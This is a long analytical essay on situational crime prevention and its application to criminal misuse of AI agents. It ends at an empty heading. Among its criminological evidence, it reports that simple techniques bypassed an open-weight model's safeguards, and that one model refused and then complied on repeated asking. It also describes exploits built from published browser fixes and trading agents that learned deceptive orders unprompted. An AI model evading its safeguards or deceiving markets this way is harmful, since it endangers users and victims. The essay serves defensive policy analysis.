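# Situational crime prevention and the misuse of widely available AI agents

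## Crime as opportunity, and what changes when many people hold capable AI

Situational crime prevention tries to reduce crime by changing the settings in which people offend rather than the people themselves. A typical measure is the steering lock, which makes a car slower to steal but does nothing about poverty, upbringing or character. The British criminologist Ronald Clarke developed the approach from the 1970s onwards, after early research on boys who ran away from approved schools (residential schools for young offenders). Differences between the schools explained the running away better than differences between the boys did.

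The approach matters for artificial intelligence because AI agents have spread so fast. An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human direction. An agent that can find and fix a flaw in a company's software can often help someone exploit it too, and by late 2026 anyone can download models that are only months behind the best ones. If nobody can keep capable agents away from everyone who would misuse them, can changing the situations in which misuse happens still reduce it? Criminologists have about fifty years of evidence on whether this works for ordinary crime, most of it about offences like burglary and car theft. How much of that evidence applies to AI agents depends on how much it relies on the limits of human offenders, which an agent may remove.

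### Three theories of opportunity

*What is situational crime prevention?* (College of Policing, 2022) traces the approach to two theories. One is the rational choice perspective, which Clarke and Derek Cornish set out in 1986. It holds that people decide whether and how to offend by weighing what they stand to gain against the risk and effort. The choice can be hasty, drunken or badly informed, so long as the offender responds to the conditions in front of him. A shoplifter and a fraudster weigh different things, so the analysis has to take one kind of offence at a time.

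Routine activity theory, which Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson published in 1979, focuses on the criminal event more than on the offender's decision. A crime needs a likely offender and a suitable target to meet where no capable guardian is present. Cohen and Felson used the theory to explain why burglary and robbery in the United States rose through the 1960s while incomes and schooling improved. They argued that crime rose because more homes stood empty during the day and more of the goods inside were light and valuable. Crime can therefore rise or fall even if the number of people inclined to commit it stays the same. The College of Policing counts locks and other devices as guardians, alongside guards and police officers. For AI, it is more useful to define a guardian narrowly, as a person or system that protects a target and can notice and stop an offence. A lock then counts as target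 hardening, which means making a target physically or technically harder to attack.

The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Understanding situational crime prevention* adds a third theory, about where crimes happen. Crime pattern theory, developed mainly by Patricia and Paul Brantingham in Canada, holds that offenders find their targets in areas they already know: near home, work and the places where they spend their free time, and along the routes between. Offences cluster where those areas overlap with attractive targets. The Institute lists three such concentrations, which are "hot spots" (a few places), "hot products" (a few kinds of goods) and repeat victims. This clustering helps a great deal to make prevention affordable, because a measure at a few places can cover a large share of the problem.

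### Clarke's definition and the five groups of techniques

Under Clarke's 1997 definition, situational measures target a highly specific kind of crime. They manage, design or alter the immediate environment as systematically and permanently as possible, and they make the crime harder, riskier, less rewarding or less excusable, as judged by a wide range of offenders. To the theory and the techniques, the Australian Institute of Criminology adds a working method in which researchers and practitioners define a problem together, try a solution, evaluate it and publish the result. A list of sensible precautions therefore counts as situational prevention only if someone has worked out which crime the precautions interrupt and checked that they do.

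In 2003, Cornish and Clarke sorted 25 techniques of situational crime prevention into five groups. The table gives an everyday example and an AI example for each group.

| Group | Everyday example | Example involving AI |
|---|---|---|
| Increase the effort | Steering locks on cars | A provider checks a customer's identity and employer before it unlocks advanced hacking functions |
| Increase the risk | Cameras in a car park | A provider logs what its agents do and reports suspected intrusions to the police |
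| Reduce the rewards | Dye packs that ruin stolen banknotes | A bank holds large first payments to a new payee, so that victims of AI-written scams can recall the money |
| Reduce provocations | Separate entrances for rival football supporters | An incident report leaves out the details that would let readers copy an AI-assisted attack |
| Remove excuses | A sign that states the rule where people tend to break it | An agent asks the user to confirm ownership of a network before scanning it for weaknesses |

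The College of Policing observes that measures against neighbourhood crime tend to fall into the first two groups, effort and risk. The best-known controls on AI models do too. Refusals and identity checks raise effort, while logs and account bans raise risk. But these controls only work when a provider stands between the user and the model. The bank's delay works without a provider and hinders the fraudster equally whichever model wrote the message, which matters more as models move outside their providers' control.

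### Crimes with, against and by AI

King, Aggarwal and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Crime*, introduced the term "AI-Crime" for criminal acts in which AI plays an essential part. They searched the literature in October 2017 and offered two research experiments as evidence that such crime was feasible. In one, researchers used social media users' past behaviour and public profiles to generate phishing messages (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) tailored to each person. In the other, trading agents in a simulated market learned by trial and error to place false orders that misled other traders. The agents had not been instructed to do this, but training reinforced it because it was profitable.

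The two experiments differ in who has the criminal purpose. *A Criminology of Machines* (Campedelli, 2025) describes a 2021 classification by Keith Hayward and Matthijs Maas based on such differences. In crimes *with* AI, a person uses AI as a tool, as in the phishing case. Crimes *against* AI exploit weaknesses in AI systems, for example by corrupting a model's training data. In crimes *by* AI, the system's own autonomy contributes to the crime, as with the simulated traders or an agent that bought illegal goods online.

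What follows is mainly about crimes that people commit with AI, a focus Campedelli would find too narrow. He argues that criminologists should stop treating AI only as a tool, because agents that interact with one another may produce offences that no human planned, and theories built for humans may not explain them. That is a fair concern about crimes committed by AI, but when a person has set the criminal goal, the rational choice perspective can still describe that person's decisions. The person may now let the agent choose the target and method, so a preventive measure has to discourage both the person and the agent. Agents that break rules on their own are relevant here mainly as evidence of whether a control works on agents at all.

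### How far capable models have spread

A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, so the provider can monitor use, refuse requests and ban users. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and its developer then cannot monitor its use or withdraw it. The lag between the best hosted models and the best open-weight ones is therefore a rough measure of how long providers can control access to a new capability.

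In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka measured the lag between open-weight and closed models in days. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The best hosted model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Several earlier flagship open-weight releases were also two to six months behind, starting with Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, at 71 days. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

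Other measures give different estimates of how far open-weight models lag. The research group Epoch AI lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months for January to May 2026 on its page *Open-weight models*. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the gap at roughly four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions are hidden from outsiders. One plausible reason is that developers, deliberately or not, fit their models to the public tests. If so, a criminal who downloads an open-weight model gets a somewhat less capable one than its public scores suggest.

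For intrusion and some kinds of fraud, hacking ability matters more than general ability. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared models on the cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's capabilities index and found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, led the open-weight models. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the best closed models had reached 171. They warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

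In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. This looks shorter than Lee and Barry's result mostly because the two measured to different dates. AISI counted up to the open-weight model's release, whereas Lee and Barry counted up to October, about two months after GLM-5.3 came out. By AISI's method, GLM-5.3 was about four or five months behind. The American government's testing centre, CAISI, reached a similar figure for the previous version, GLM-5.2, whose hacking ability in June 2026 resembled that of a closed model from February.

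Raschka's December figure is newer than these, but it does not show that the lag in hacking has shrunk to three months, because the most capable open-weight model overall may well not be the most useful one to an intruder. Before publishing the files for Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot said that it had reduced the model's offensive capabilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

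GLM-5.3 shows what attackers can still do with a model despite a lag of this size. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. They work at Anthropic, which sells competing hosted models, but AISI saw similar results with other open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but complied after the testers asked again a few times. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The model worked backwards from the fixes to the flaws and built working attacks on six recent releases, for about $1,000 of computing each. The victim only had to load a web page,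 and the attacker could then read files and steal saved passwords.

Many people can afford a thousand dollars, but that doesn't mean everyone has such an agent. Moonshot describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a model in the three-trillion-parameter class (parameters are the numbers that make up a model). That is far too large for a home computer, so most users would have to rent machines. Size may not be a barrier for long. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards caught up with the best models of the day within a year or less. Defenders can use the same model files, and AISI regards the months of lag as their time to prepare.

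### What the approach takes for granted

Where situational prevention works, it relies on certain facts about offenders and offences. Four of these seem less likely to hold when the offender has an AI agent.

Offenders have limited patience and knowledge. A lock that takes ten minutes to defeat is worth fitting if most thieves will not spend that long on it or do not know how to defeat it. An AI agent can supply some of the patience and knowledge they lack. One AISI test simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which the institute estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model for hacking in July, kept pace with a stronger closed model as far as step 11 and then stalled, even though the network had no active defenders. Each run cost an estimated $46.

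When a measure closes one opportunity, offenders may turn to another place, time, target, method or type of crime, which criminologists call displacement. How often they do so should depend on how much time, money, skill and risk the next-best option involves. According to crime pattern theory, switching can be hard because offenders look for targets in places they know, and a burglar knows a limited number of streets. An AI agent can make this search easier by examining thousands of websites it has never visited before. It is less clear that agents make other parts of switching easier, such as finding someone to move stolen money.

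Guardianship also assumes that guardians can see what offenders are doing. King and colleagues described three ways in which monitoring of AI-Crime might fail. An autonomous system may make an offence harder to trace to a person. It may also act too quickly, or in too complicated a way, for those monitoring it to follow, and running fake accounts on social media costs far less than paying people to detect them. Finally, an offence may span several platforms, each of which monitors only its own activity. Open-weight models add another problem because they can run on private machines, where no provider can see how they are used. But an attack still has to reach its target, and a bank, an employer or a platform may detect it there even if nobody could have detected it at the source.

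The last assumption is that a single offence does bounded harm. A burglar can empty one house in an evening, so a measure that stops nine burglaries in ten prevents about nine-tenths of the damage, and researchers can judge it by counting offences before and after. But one working attack on Firefox, which has about 200 million users, can be used against any of them who have not yet received the fix. Researchers would learn very little from counting attacks that could each kill thousands of people, because the one attempt that got through could do more harm than the nine that were stopped would have done together.

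## Evidence that removing opportunities reduces the total amount of crime

Situational prevention would achieve very little if every thief who met a locked car took an unlocked one instead. Whether thieves do this is hard to test, because owners mostly choose their own security, and people who buy good locks tend to live and park in different places from people who don't. The best evidence comes from changes that a government or an industry made for everyone at once, or for only some targets for reasons unrelated to their risk.

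### Household gas and suicide

The best-known case shows what happened to suicide, rather than crime, when a method disappeared. In the early 1960s, British homes burned coal gas, which contained poisonous carbon monoxide. Suppliers gradually removed the carbon monoxide, largely by switching to natural gas. *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (Clarke and Mayhew, 1988) reports that suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while suicides kept rising in most other European countries. Gas accounted for 40% of suicides in England and Wales in 1963 and almost none in 1975.

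These figures allow a rough estimate of how many people switched to another method. About 2,290 people died by gas suicide in 1963, and total suicides later fell by about 2,020, so suicides by all other methods rose by only about 270. Even if all 270 people would otherwise have used gas, nearly nine in ten of the gas suicides were not replaced by suicides using another method. Other influences on suicide may have changed over those twelve years, but *The coal gas story* (Kreitman, 1976) closely links the fall in gas deaths to the gas itself. Gas deaths fell in both sexes and every age group as the carbon monoxide content of the gas came down.

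Clarke and Mayhew argued that if opportunity matters for a decision as serious as suicide, it should matter even more for crime, where motives are usually weaker. The comparison is imperfect because a suicidal crisis often passes, so someone who lacks the means one night may never try again, whereas a thief will still want money next week. In *Crime as Opportunity* (1989), Clarke and Mayhew also found smaller effects in Scotland and the Netherlands. They thought a general rise in suicide had hidden the benefit in both countries, but they could not rule out that people had switched to other methods.

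### Steering locks in West Germany and Britain

Steering locks offer a more direct test, because two countries introduced similar devices in different ways. West Germany required an anti-theft device on new cars, and on all but the slowest motorcycles, from July 1961, and on existing vehicles by the end of June 1962. In Britain, manufacturers agreed with the Home Office (the interior ministry) to fit locks from 1970 and 1971, but only to new cars.

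Webb (1994), in *Steering Column Locks and Motor Vehicle Theft*, found that West German vehicle thefts were 20% lower in 1963 than in 1960. Earlier accounts reported a 63% fall in car theft, but they used statistics that included motorcycles in the first year and not in the second. Thefts had returned to their old level by 1970, but there were far more vehicles on the road by then, so the risk to each one was still well below what it had been.

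Vehicle thefts in Britain were 42% higher in 1973 than in 1969. London figures in the textbook chapter *Situational measures and mechanisms* help explain why fitting locks to new cars had made so little difference. Thefts of new cars fell from 192 in 1969 to 47 in 1973, but thefts of older cars rose from 725 to 871, leaving the total almost unchanged at 918, compared with 917 in 1969. Webb reports that cars without locks were also becoming scarcer, so the risk to each of them nearly doubled.

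Some German thieves also switched to other vehicles. By 1980, mopeds and motorcycles made up 70% of vehicle thefts, partly because the steering-lock law exempted the smallest mopeds and partly because a thief can wheel a locked motorcycle away. Motorcycle theft then fell sharply after West Germany made helmets compulsory, and car theft did not rise again in its place. Webb takes this as support for the idea that the sudden, universal introduction of steering locks in cars had destroyed a culture of car theft among young people.

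Britain eventually benefited as older cars were scrapped. Between 1980 and 1990, vehicle theft rose only from 169 to 204 per 100,000 vehicles, while thefts from inside vehicles doubled. But a growing share of stolen cars was never returned to their owners. The locks probably stopped many joyriders but far fewer thieves who stole cars to sell.

### Electronic immobilisers

An electronic immobiliser stops the engine from starting unless a chip in the key transmits the right code. This defeats hot-wiring, in which a thief starts the car by joining the ignition wires. The European Union required immobilisers in all new cars from October 1998.

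In *The Engine Immobilizer*, van Ours and Vollaard (2013) measured the effect of immobilizers in the Netherlands by following 24 car models from 1995 to 2008. Manufacturers had made immobilizers standard in different years for different models, so they could separate the effect of the device from the effects of the car's age, the model's popularity with thieves and the national trend. They also checked whether thefts of unprotected cars rose once protected versions of the same model were on sale.

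Their published version, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), concludes that the device reduced car theft by 40%, after allowing for extra thefts of cars without it. The working paper had put the reduction at 46% to 50%. Those higher figures seem to come from reading a coefficient from a logarithmic model directly as a percentage. A coefficient of −0.46 means a fall of about 37%, because e^(−0.46) is about 0.63. Extra thefts of older cars offset roughly a third of the protective effect. Preventing one theft required fitting the device to 34 cars at €50 each, or €1,700 in total. The working paper cites estimates that a vehicle theft costs society €5,000 to €12,000.

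The protection was about twice as strong for small, cheap cars as for larger ones. Van Ours and Vollaard think this is because joyriders tend to take cheap cars from the street, while professionals want expensive ones and will work harder for them.

*The great American car crime decline* (Farrell, 2025) found an even larger effect on thefts of new General Motors cars fitted with immobilisers, which the company began adding to its most stolen models in 1986. Annual thefts of those models fell from 9.5 per 1,000 cars in 1983–88 to 2.1 in 1992–95. The rate for similar models without immobilisers fell only from 4.5 to 4.3.

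General Motors had a legal reason to fit immobilisers. A 1984 law made manufacturers mark the parts of frequently stolen models, so that police could trace them, unless the cars had a device that worked as well. Marking reduced theft by as much as 20% while cars were new, but the effect vanished by the time they were two years old, perhaps because professional thieves learned to remove the marks. Marking was meant to increase the thief's risk of being caught, whereas the immobiliser increased the effort needed to steal the car. The successful devices in England and Wales also seem to have increased the effort rather than the risk, since the police solved about the same proportion of vehicle crimes throughout the rise and fall in theft.

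### Does security explain the fall in crime since the 1990s?

Car theft, burglary and violence have all fallen a long way in many rich countries since the 1990s. Graham Farrell, Nick Tilley and Andromachi Tseloni have argued that better security explains much of the fall, an idea known as the security hypothesis. On this account, car theft and burglary fell because fewer cars were easy to steal and fewer houses were easy to break into. The effect on violence would be indirect, because stealing a car is often a teenager's first serious offence, and someone who cannot steal one may never go on to anything worse.

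In *Reducing criminal opportunity* (2016), Morgan, Shaw and colleagues tested the hypothesis for the Home Office by comparing seven countries. They estimated when half of each country's vehicles had immobilisers, and compared recorded vehicle thefts in the five years before and after that point.

| Nation | Half of vehicles protected | Change in thefts, five years before | Change in thefts, five years after |
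|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | 2000 | −33% | −41% |
| Scotland | 2000 | −31% | −35% |
| Netherlands | 2000 | −5% | −44% |
| Sweden | 2000 | +9% | −39% |
| Australia | 2000 | +9% | −46% |
| United States | 2006 | −2% | −34% |
| Canada | 2006 | −6% | −46% |

Vehicle thefts fell by at least a third in every place studied once half the vehicles had immobilisers, even though places reached that level at different times. But in England and Wales thefts had been falling since 1993, when fewer than 5% of vehicles had immobilisers, and in those early years thefts of cars without security also fell sharply. Burglary peaked at about the same time. Morgan and colleagues therefore suspect that broader changes also contributed, such as changes in policing, the economy, imprisonment or drug use. They tentatively attribute between a quarter and a half of the fall in vehicle theft in England and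 Wales to immobilisers.

Supporters of the security hypothesis reply that a few devices can prevent many thefts if they are fitted to the cars most at risk. *On the Origins of the Crime Drop* (Farrell and Brown, 2016) found that effective security had reached some high-risk vehicles in England and Wales from the mid-1980s. That could explain an early fall in total thefts, but it less convincingly explains why unprotected cars became safer too.

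Comparing protected and unprotected cars is probably the best way to separate the explanations. A stronger economy or the end of a drug epidemic should reduce thefts of both, whereas immobilisers should reduce thefts of protected cars relative to unprotected ones, as they did at General Motors. In Australia, however, thefts of old and new cars fell together. Farrell attributes this to a national programme that added immobilisers to older cars, but Morgan and colleagues could find large-scale retrofitting only in Western Australia.

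The evidence that immobilisers reduced total car theft is strong, although their share of the decline is uncertain. The evidence that better security reduced burglary is also good. In England and Wales, the decline in burglary in the 1990s came entirely from forced entries, as we would expect if better locks were the cause. The Police Foundation's *Modes of Prevention* (2026) accepts security as the likely cause of the international falls in both crimes. The evidence that security reduced violence is much weaker. The Office for National Statistics estimates that violence in England and Wales in the year to June 2026 was 79% below its 1995 peak. Car security can explain that fall only if it kept large numbers of young people out of crime altogether, which Farrell raises only as a possibility.

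Fraud made up 4.5 million of the 9.7 million incidents in the same survey, but comparable estimates go back only to the year ending March 2017, so we can't use them to check whether people who would once have stolen cars turned to fraud instead.

### What the successes had in common, and what AI lacks

The measures that clearly reduced the total covered nearly every target, and they worked better when they did so quickly. Every household on the gas network received the safer gas, and West Germany protected its cars within about a year. In Britain, only 37% of London's cars had locks by 1973. In Australia, car thefts kept rising until 2001 because many cars still lacked immobilisers.

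Nothing comparable exists for AI models. A provider can change the safeguards on a hosted model for all its users at once, but open-weight models remain available, as Britain's older cars did. They may be a more lasting problem than the cars, because model files do not wear out and developers keep releasing better ones. Wide coverage is easier to achieve in the software that potential victims use. A browser that updates itself can protect most of its users quickly, although much other software does not update automatically.

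Steering locks and immobilisers also came as standard, which mattered because few people add security themselves. In a 2005 Dutch survey, almost 90% of car owners had no security device beyond those that came with the car. Providers of hosted models similarly build in refusals and logging. Developers can train refusals into an open-weight model too, but the comparison with cars no longer holds, because a car's owner wants the immobiliser to work, while someone planning a crime wants the model's safeguards to fail and has the files on his own machine. Simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards in most of Anthropic's simulated tests.

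The most successful devices also required no action from the people they protected. Most drivers do not know that their car has an immobiliser. Automatic updates and spam filters require almost no action from computer users, but someone reading a fraudster's convincing message still has to decide whether to believe it. A bank that delays suspicious payments by default partly protects that person.

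Finally, car thieves had no equally easy substitute once hot-wiring was blocked. They had to steal the key or haul the car away on a truck. Someone refused by a hosted model, however, can switch to an open-weight model that is only months behind and probably good enough to write most scam messages. The gap may matter for the hardest intrusions, but only until open-weight models catch up.

Morgan and colleagues note that nearly every car thief has to drive the car away, which made it hard to find a substitute method. Burglars can choose among several doors and windows. Thieves who steal from inside vehicles also have several ways in, which is why the evidence that security reduced those thefts is less clear. A company network is more like a house, because an attacker can try several ways in. Fraud may be closer to car theft, because the fraudster has to get the money out no matter how the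 message was written.

### Thieves eventually adapt

The main objection to all this evidence is that determined offenders learn to defeat each device, so the benefit is only temporary. Steering locks did lose much of their effect. According to a study that Farrell quotes, by the mid-1980s thieves used one well-known method to get past the ignition lock in perhaps 80% of American vehicle thefts. They typically broke open the steering column and forced the mechanism with a screwdriver.

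Immobilisers worked for longer. Van Ours and Vollaard report that thieves took about ten years to find an electronic way round them, by reprogramming the car's computer. Meanwhile, a minority of thieves had switched to stealing keys, sometimes through burglary or robbery, which can harm victims more than the loss of a parked car. In 2016 Morgan and colleagues noted that electronic bypass tools were available but that few thieves seemed to use them. Their most worrying explanation was that thieves had not yet heard about the tools.

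Keyless theft seems to have spread since. Auto Express reports that thieves copied or manipulated the key's signal in 58% of car thefts in England and Wales in the year to March 2024, compared with 14% in 2019. According to Bodyshop Magazine's *Nearly 100,000 vehicle thefts reported in a year*, thieves took about 96,000 vehicles in the year to June 2025, up from 58,000 in 2016–17. Manufacturers had created this opportunity by adding keyless entry for convenience. The NVCRP reports that Britain has now made it illegal to possess devices for keyless theft. Similar tools are spreading in America. *Don’t leave your car keys by the front door* (Mann, 2026) describes thieves around Baltimore cloning keys with inexpensive devices.

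Even so, electronic theft has reversed only a small part of the fall in car theft. Farrell reports that in 2023, well after electronic theft had become common, the car theft rate in England and Wales was 86% below its 1992 peak. In the United States, PropertyCasualty360 (2026) reports that thefts fell 17% in 2024 and another 23% in 2025, to 659,880 vehicles, and *Car Thefts Keep Falling, but a Quarter-Million Stolen Vehicles in Six Months* (Walford, 2026) reports a further 21% fall for the first half of 2026. Even if thieves can defeat a device after ten years, it has prevented thefts in the meantime, and some of the people it deterred will have grown out of crime by then.

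That reply depends on how slowly offenders learn, and a recent American case suggests that they can learn quickly once a method is shared. Consumer Reports describes how social media posts explained how to steal some Hyundai and Kia models that lacked modern anti-theft systems. Thefts surged among people who had not needed to discover the method themselves. An AI agent can also supply such knowledge, and it can carry out some of the work, as GLM-5.3 did with the Firefox fixes.

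Thefts of Hyundais and Kias have fallen for three years in a row, largely because of software updates and other measures by the manufacturers. Defenders against AI misuse may have to deliver similar fixes within days, before an agent can examine a fix and identify the flaw it corrects.

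## Displacement: how it works, how it is measured and how often it occurs

Displacement can be almost total or fairly modest. After manufacturers began fitting steering locks to new cars only, thefts of older cars in London rose by almost exactly as much as thefts of new cars fell. In the Netherlands, extra thefts of older cars offset only about a third of the protection that immobilisers gave. Criminologists have tested for displacement several hundred times, mostly in street crime. They know a fair amount about when offenders move to a nearby street but much less about when they change their methods or targets, which is what people with AI agents seem most likely to do.

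### Five ways to switch

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement*, written for police officers, sets out five forms of displacement: place, time, target, method and type of crime. If a town fits alarms and better locks to every house on one estate, a burglar who used to work there can try another estate or come back at an hour when nobody will answer the alarm. He can break into the estate's garages instead of its houses, or talk his way through a front door instead of forcing a window. He can also give up burglary and steal from shops.

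Displacement is a change that existing offenders make. If police arrest a drug dealer and a newcomer takes over his corner, the Center calls that offender replacement. Displacement depends on how hard it is for a blocked offender to do something else, whereas replacement depends on whether the opportunity remains and who else wants it. If a bank gets one fraudster arrested, the opportunity remains for the next one. Making stolen money recoverable would make fraud less attractive to both.

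Displacement can also leave people better off. The Center calls it benign when the new crimes do less harm than the old ones, for example because robbers have turned to petty theft, or because the same number of crimes is spread over many victims instead of falling repeatedly on a few. It is malign when the new crimes do more harm, as when a thief who cannot hot-wire a car breaks into a house for the keys. A simple count of crimes can miss this difference. If a scheme prevents 100 burglaries and causes 100 pickpocketings, the total has not changed, but most victims would call it an improvement. Some researchers therefore convert each type of crime into an estimated cost to society before comparing them.

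Some displacement is benign in one respect and malign in another. Someone banned from a hosted model may switch to a weaker open-weight model, which limits what he can do, but nobody can see what he does with it.

### Why many offenders do not switch

The criminologist Nick Tilley has a thought experiment for people who believe that displacement is always total. He asks whether crime would go up if everyone removed all their locks, alarms and guards, and almost everybody says yes. That answer implies that adding security can reduce crime, because if displacement were always total, the number of crimes would be the same with or without security.

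Burglars' own accounts also suggest that displacement is limited. Trevor Bennett and Richard Wright interviewed burglars for *Burglars on Burglary* (1984) and asked what they did when something stopped them from committing an offence. Only 43% said they would look for another opportunity. Some took the setback as a sign of bad luck and gave up for the day. Burglars may not do what they tell an interviewer, and someone who gives up for the day may return tomorrow, but these answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that offenders will commit a fixed amount of crime whatever obstacles they meet.

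The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* names three conditions that make switching more likely: strong motivation, familiarity with the alternatives, and other opportunities close at hand.

Offenders vary in how motivated they are to find another opportunity when one is blocked. People who steal to pay for an addiction, or who make their living from crime, will put effort into finding an alternative. A casual shoplifter probably won't travel to a distant supermarket because the local one has improved its security. People who offend in anger are also less likely to switch, because their anger is usually tied to one situation. When the authorities in part of London closed streets to traffic and policed street prostitution heavily, researchers found little sign that the women had moved to other areas. Many were not committed to prostitution and had done it because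 it was an easy way to make money, so they stopped when it became harder.

Familiarity matters because an offender who moves to a new area does not know who is watching or how to get away. The criminologist John Eck used the term "familiarity decay" to describe how offenders become less likely to choose a target the further it lies from places they know. Similarly, a thief whose way of stealing cars is blocked would have to learn another, and most opportunistic offenders will not bother. Those who do learn a new method commit fewer crimes while learning it. In illegal markets, rivals may also defend their territory against newcomers.

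The third condition, nearby opportunity, is hard to predict. Some places, such as a well-known drug market, draw offenders from elsewhere. The Center expects displacement into the streets next to such places, since these offenders came on purpose and already know the area. Other researchers argue the reverse, because the next street probably lacks whatever drew the offenders. Both could be right, since some attractions, such as a late-night crowd, spill into the next street and others, such as a cheque-cashing shop, do not. Displacement from railway stations is easier to predict. Much of the crime there happens because large numbers of people pass through and some take a chance when they see one. These people were not looking for an opportunity, so they have little reason to seek another if that one is removed.

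An AI agent seems likely to change familiarity most, because it can supply knowledge its user lacks. It may also reduce the determination a casual offender needs, though it does not make him more determined.

### How protection can spread

A measure can also reduce crime among people it does not cover. Ronald Clarke and David Weisburd named this diffusion of benefits in 1994 and proposed two reasons for it. The first, deterrence, is that offenders may be unsure how far the measure reaches, so they avoid unprotected targets too. The second, discouragement, is that they may know roughly where it reaches but decide that finding the remaining easy targets is no longer worth the trouble.

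In Liverpool, for example, burglary fell both in the houses that an anti-burglary scheme had protected and in unprotected houses nearby. Two studies that drew a series of rings around the protected area found that the benefit was greatest in the innermost ring and faded with distance. That fits both explanations, because a burglar has most reason to be unsure about the streets right next to the scheme.

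Two studies of LoJack, a small radio transmitter that lets police find a stolen car, come closer to isolating the effect of uncertainty. In the United States, owners had it hidden in the car with no outside marking, so thieves could not tell which cars had one. Each new installation therefore made every car in the city a little riskier to steal. Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt found in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (1998) that most of the benefit went to people who had not bought the device.

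In Mexico, thieves could recognise the protected cars because Ford had fitted LoJack to particular models in particular states. Marco Gonzalez-Navarro, in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (2013), found that thefts of the equipped cars fell by 48%, but that for every 100 thefts the device prevented, thieves committed about 18 elsewhere. The device was still well worth having, but it caused some harm to other people.

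The same device protected other people's cars in one country and endangered them in the other, and the obvious difference is whether thieves could see it. This gives defenders against AI misuse a reason to hide some of their measures. If a bank does not reveal which payments it checks, or a company plants decoy files that an intruder cannot tell from real ones, the intruder has to treat every target as a possible trap. The effect would be weaker if an agent could test thousands of targets with little effort or risk to find the protected ones, which no car thief could do.

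### Measuring displacement

Researchers normally look for displacement by comparing three areas. The treated area receives the measure. The buffer, usually a ring around the treated area, is where they expect displaced crime to go. The control area, similar to the treated area but too far away to be affected, shows what would have happened without the measure. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Assessing Displacement* notes that a buffer can also be another method or target. After a city gates its back alleys, the buffer could be burglaries through the front door or burglaries of shops.

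Let T₀ and T₁ be the number of crimes in the treated area before and after the measure, B₀ and B₁ the numbers in the buffer, and C₀ and C₁ the numbers in the control area. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* defines the total net effect as follows:

Total net effect = (T₀ × C₁/C₀ − T₁) + (B₀ × C₁/C₀ − B₁)

The ratio C₁/C₀ is the change in the control area. Multiplying T₀ by it gives the number of crimes we would expect in the treated area without the measure, and subtracting T₁ from that gives the number prevented. The second bracket repeats this calculation for the buffer, where a negative result means displacement and a positive one means diffusion.

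Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects*, introduced a second measure, the weighted displacement quotient, which compares the change in the buffer with the change in the treated area:

Weighted displacement quotient = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) ÷ (T₁/C₁ − T₀/C₀)

An invented example shows how the two fit together.

| Area | Crimes before | Crimes after | Expected without the measure | Difference |
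|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 100 | 60 | 90 | 30 fewer |
| Buffer | 80 | 78 | 72 | 6 more |
| Control | 200 | 180 | – | – |

Crime in the control area fell by a tenth, so we would have expected 90 crimes in the treated area and 72 in the buffer. The measure prevented 30 crimes and displaced 6, for a net effect of 24. The quotient is (78/180 − 80/200) ÷ (60/180 − 100/200), which is −0.2. Multiplying its top and bottom by C₁ gives 6 ÷ −30, so the quotient is the number of displaced crimes as a share of the number prevented, with a minus sign to indicate displacement. A quotient of −1 would mean that displacement had cancelled the whole benefit, and anything above zero would mean diffusion. All this assumes that the measure worked, because if crime did not fall in the treated area there is nothing to displace.

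In this example, the buffer had fewer crimes after the measure than before. The Center advises police that a simple before-and-after comparison of the treated area and the buffer is enough for many projects. Here, that comparison would have shown 42 fewer crimes and a small diffusion of benefits. The correct result was 24 fewer crimes and some displacement, because crime was falling everywhere, which can be seen only by including the control area.

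A more serious problem is that crime counts vary by chance from year to year. If crimes occurred independently of one another, the estimate of 30 prevented crimes would have a standard error of about 15, and the estimate of 6 displaced crimes would have a standard error of about 14. We could be fairly confident that the measure had worked, but the 95% range for displacement would run from about 34 extra crimes in the buffer, enough to cancel the benefit, to about 22 fewer. Real crimes tend to cluster, which makes the true range wider. An evaluation of this size can show that a measure reduced crime where police or residents applied it, yet provide almost no information about where the offenders went.

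Researchers also have to choose the size of the buffer. If it is too large, a few displaced crimes will be hard to detect among the many that would have happened anyway, and if it is too small, the offenders may have moved beyond it. An increase in crime in the buffer does not prove that offenders moved there. After police in Newport News, Virginia, closed down a street-corner marijuana market, people claimed that it had moved to another drug market, but that market turned out to sell heroin, was much smaller, and had none of the former marijuana dealers.

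### What the reviews found

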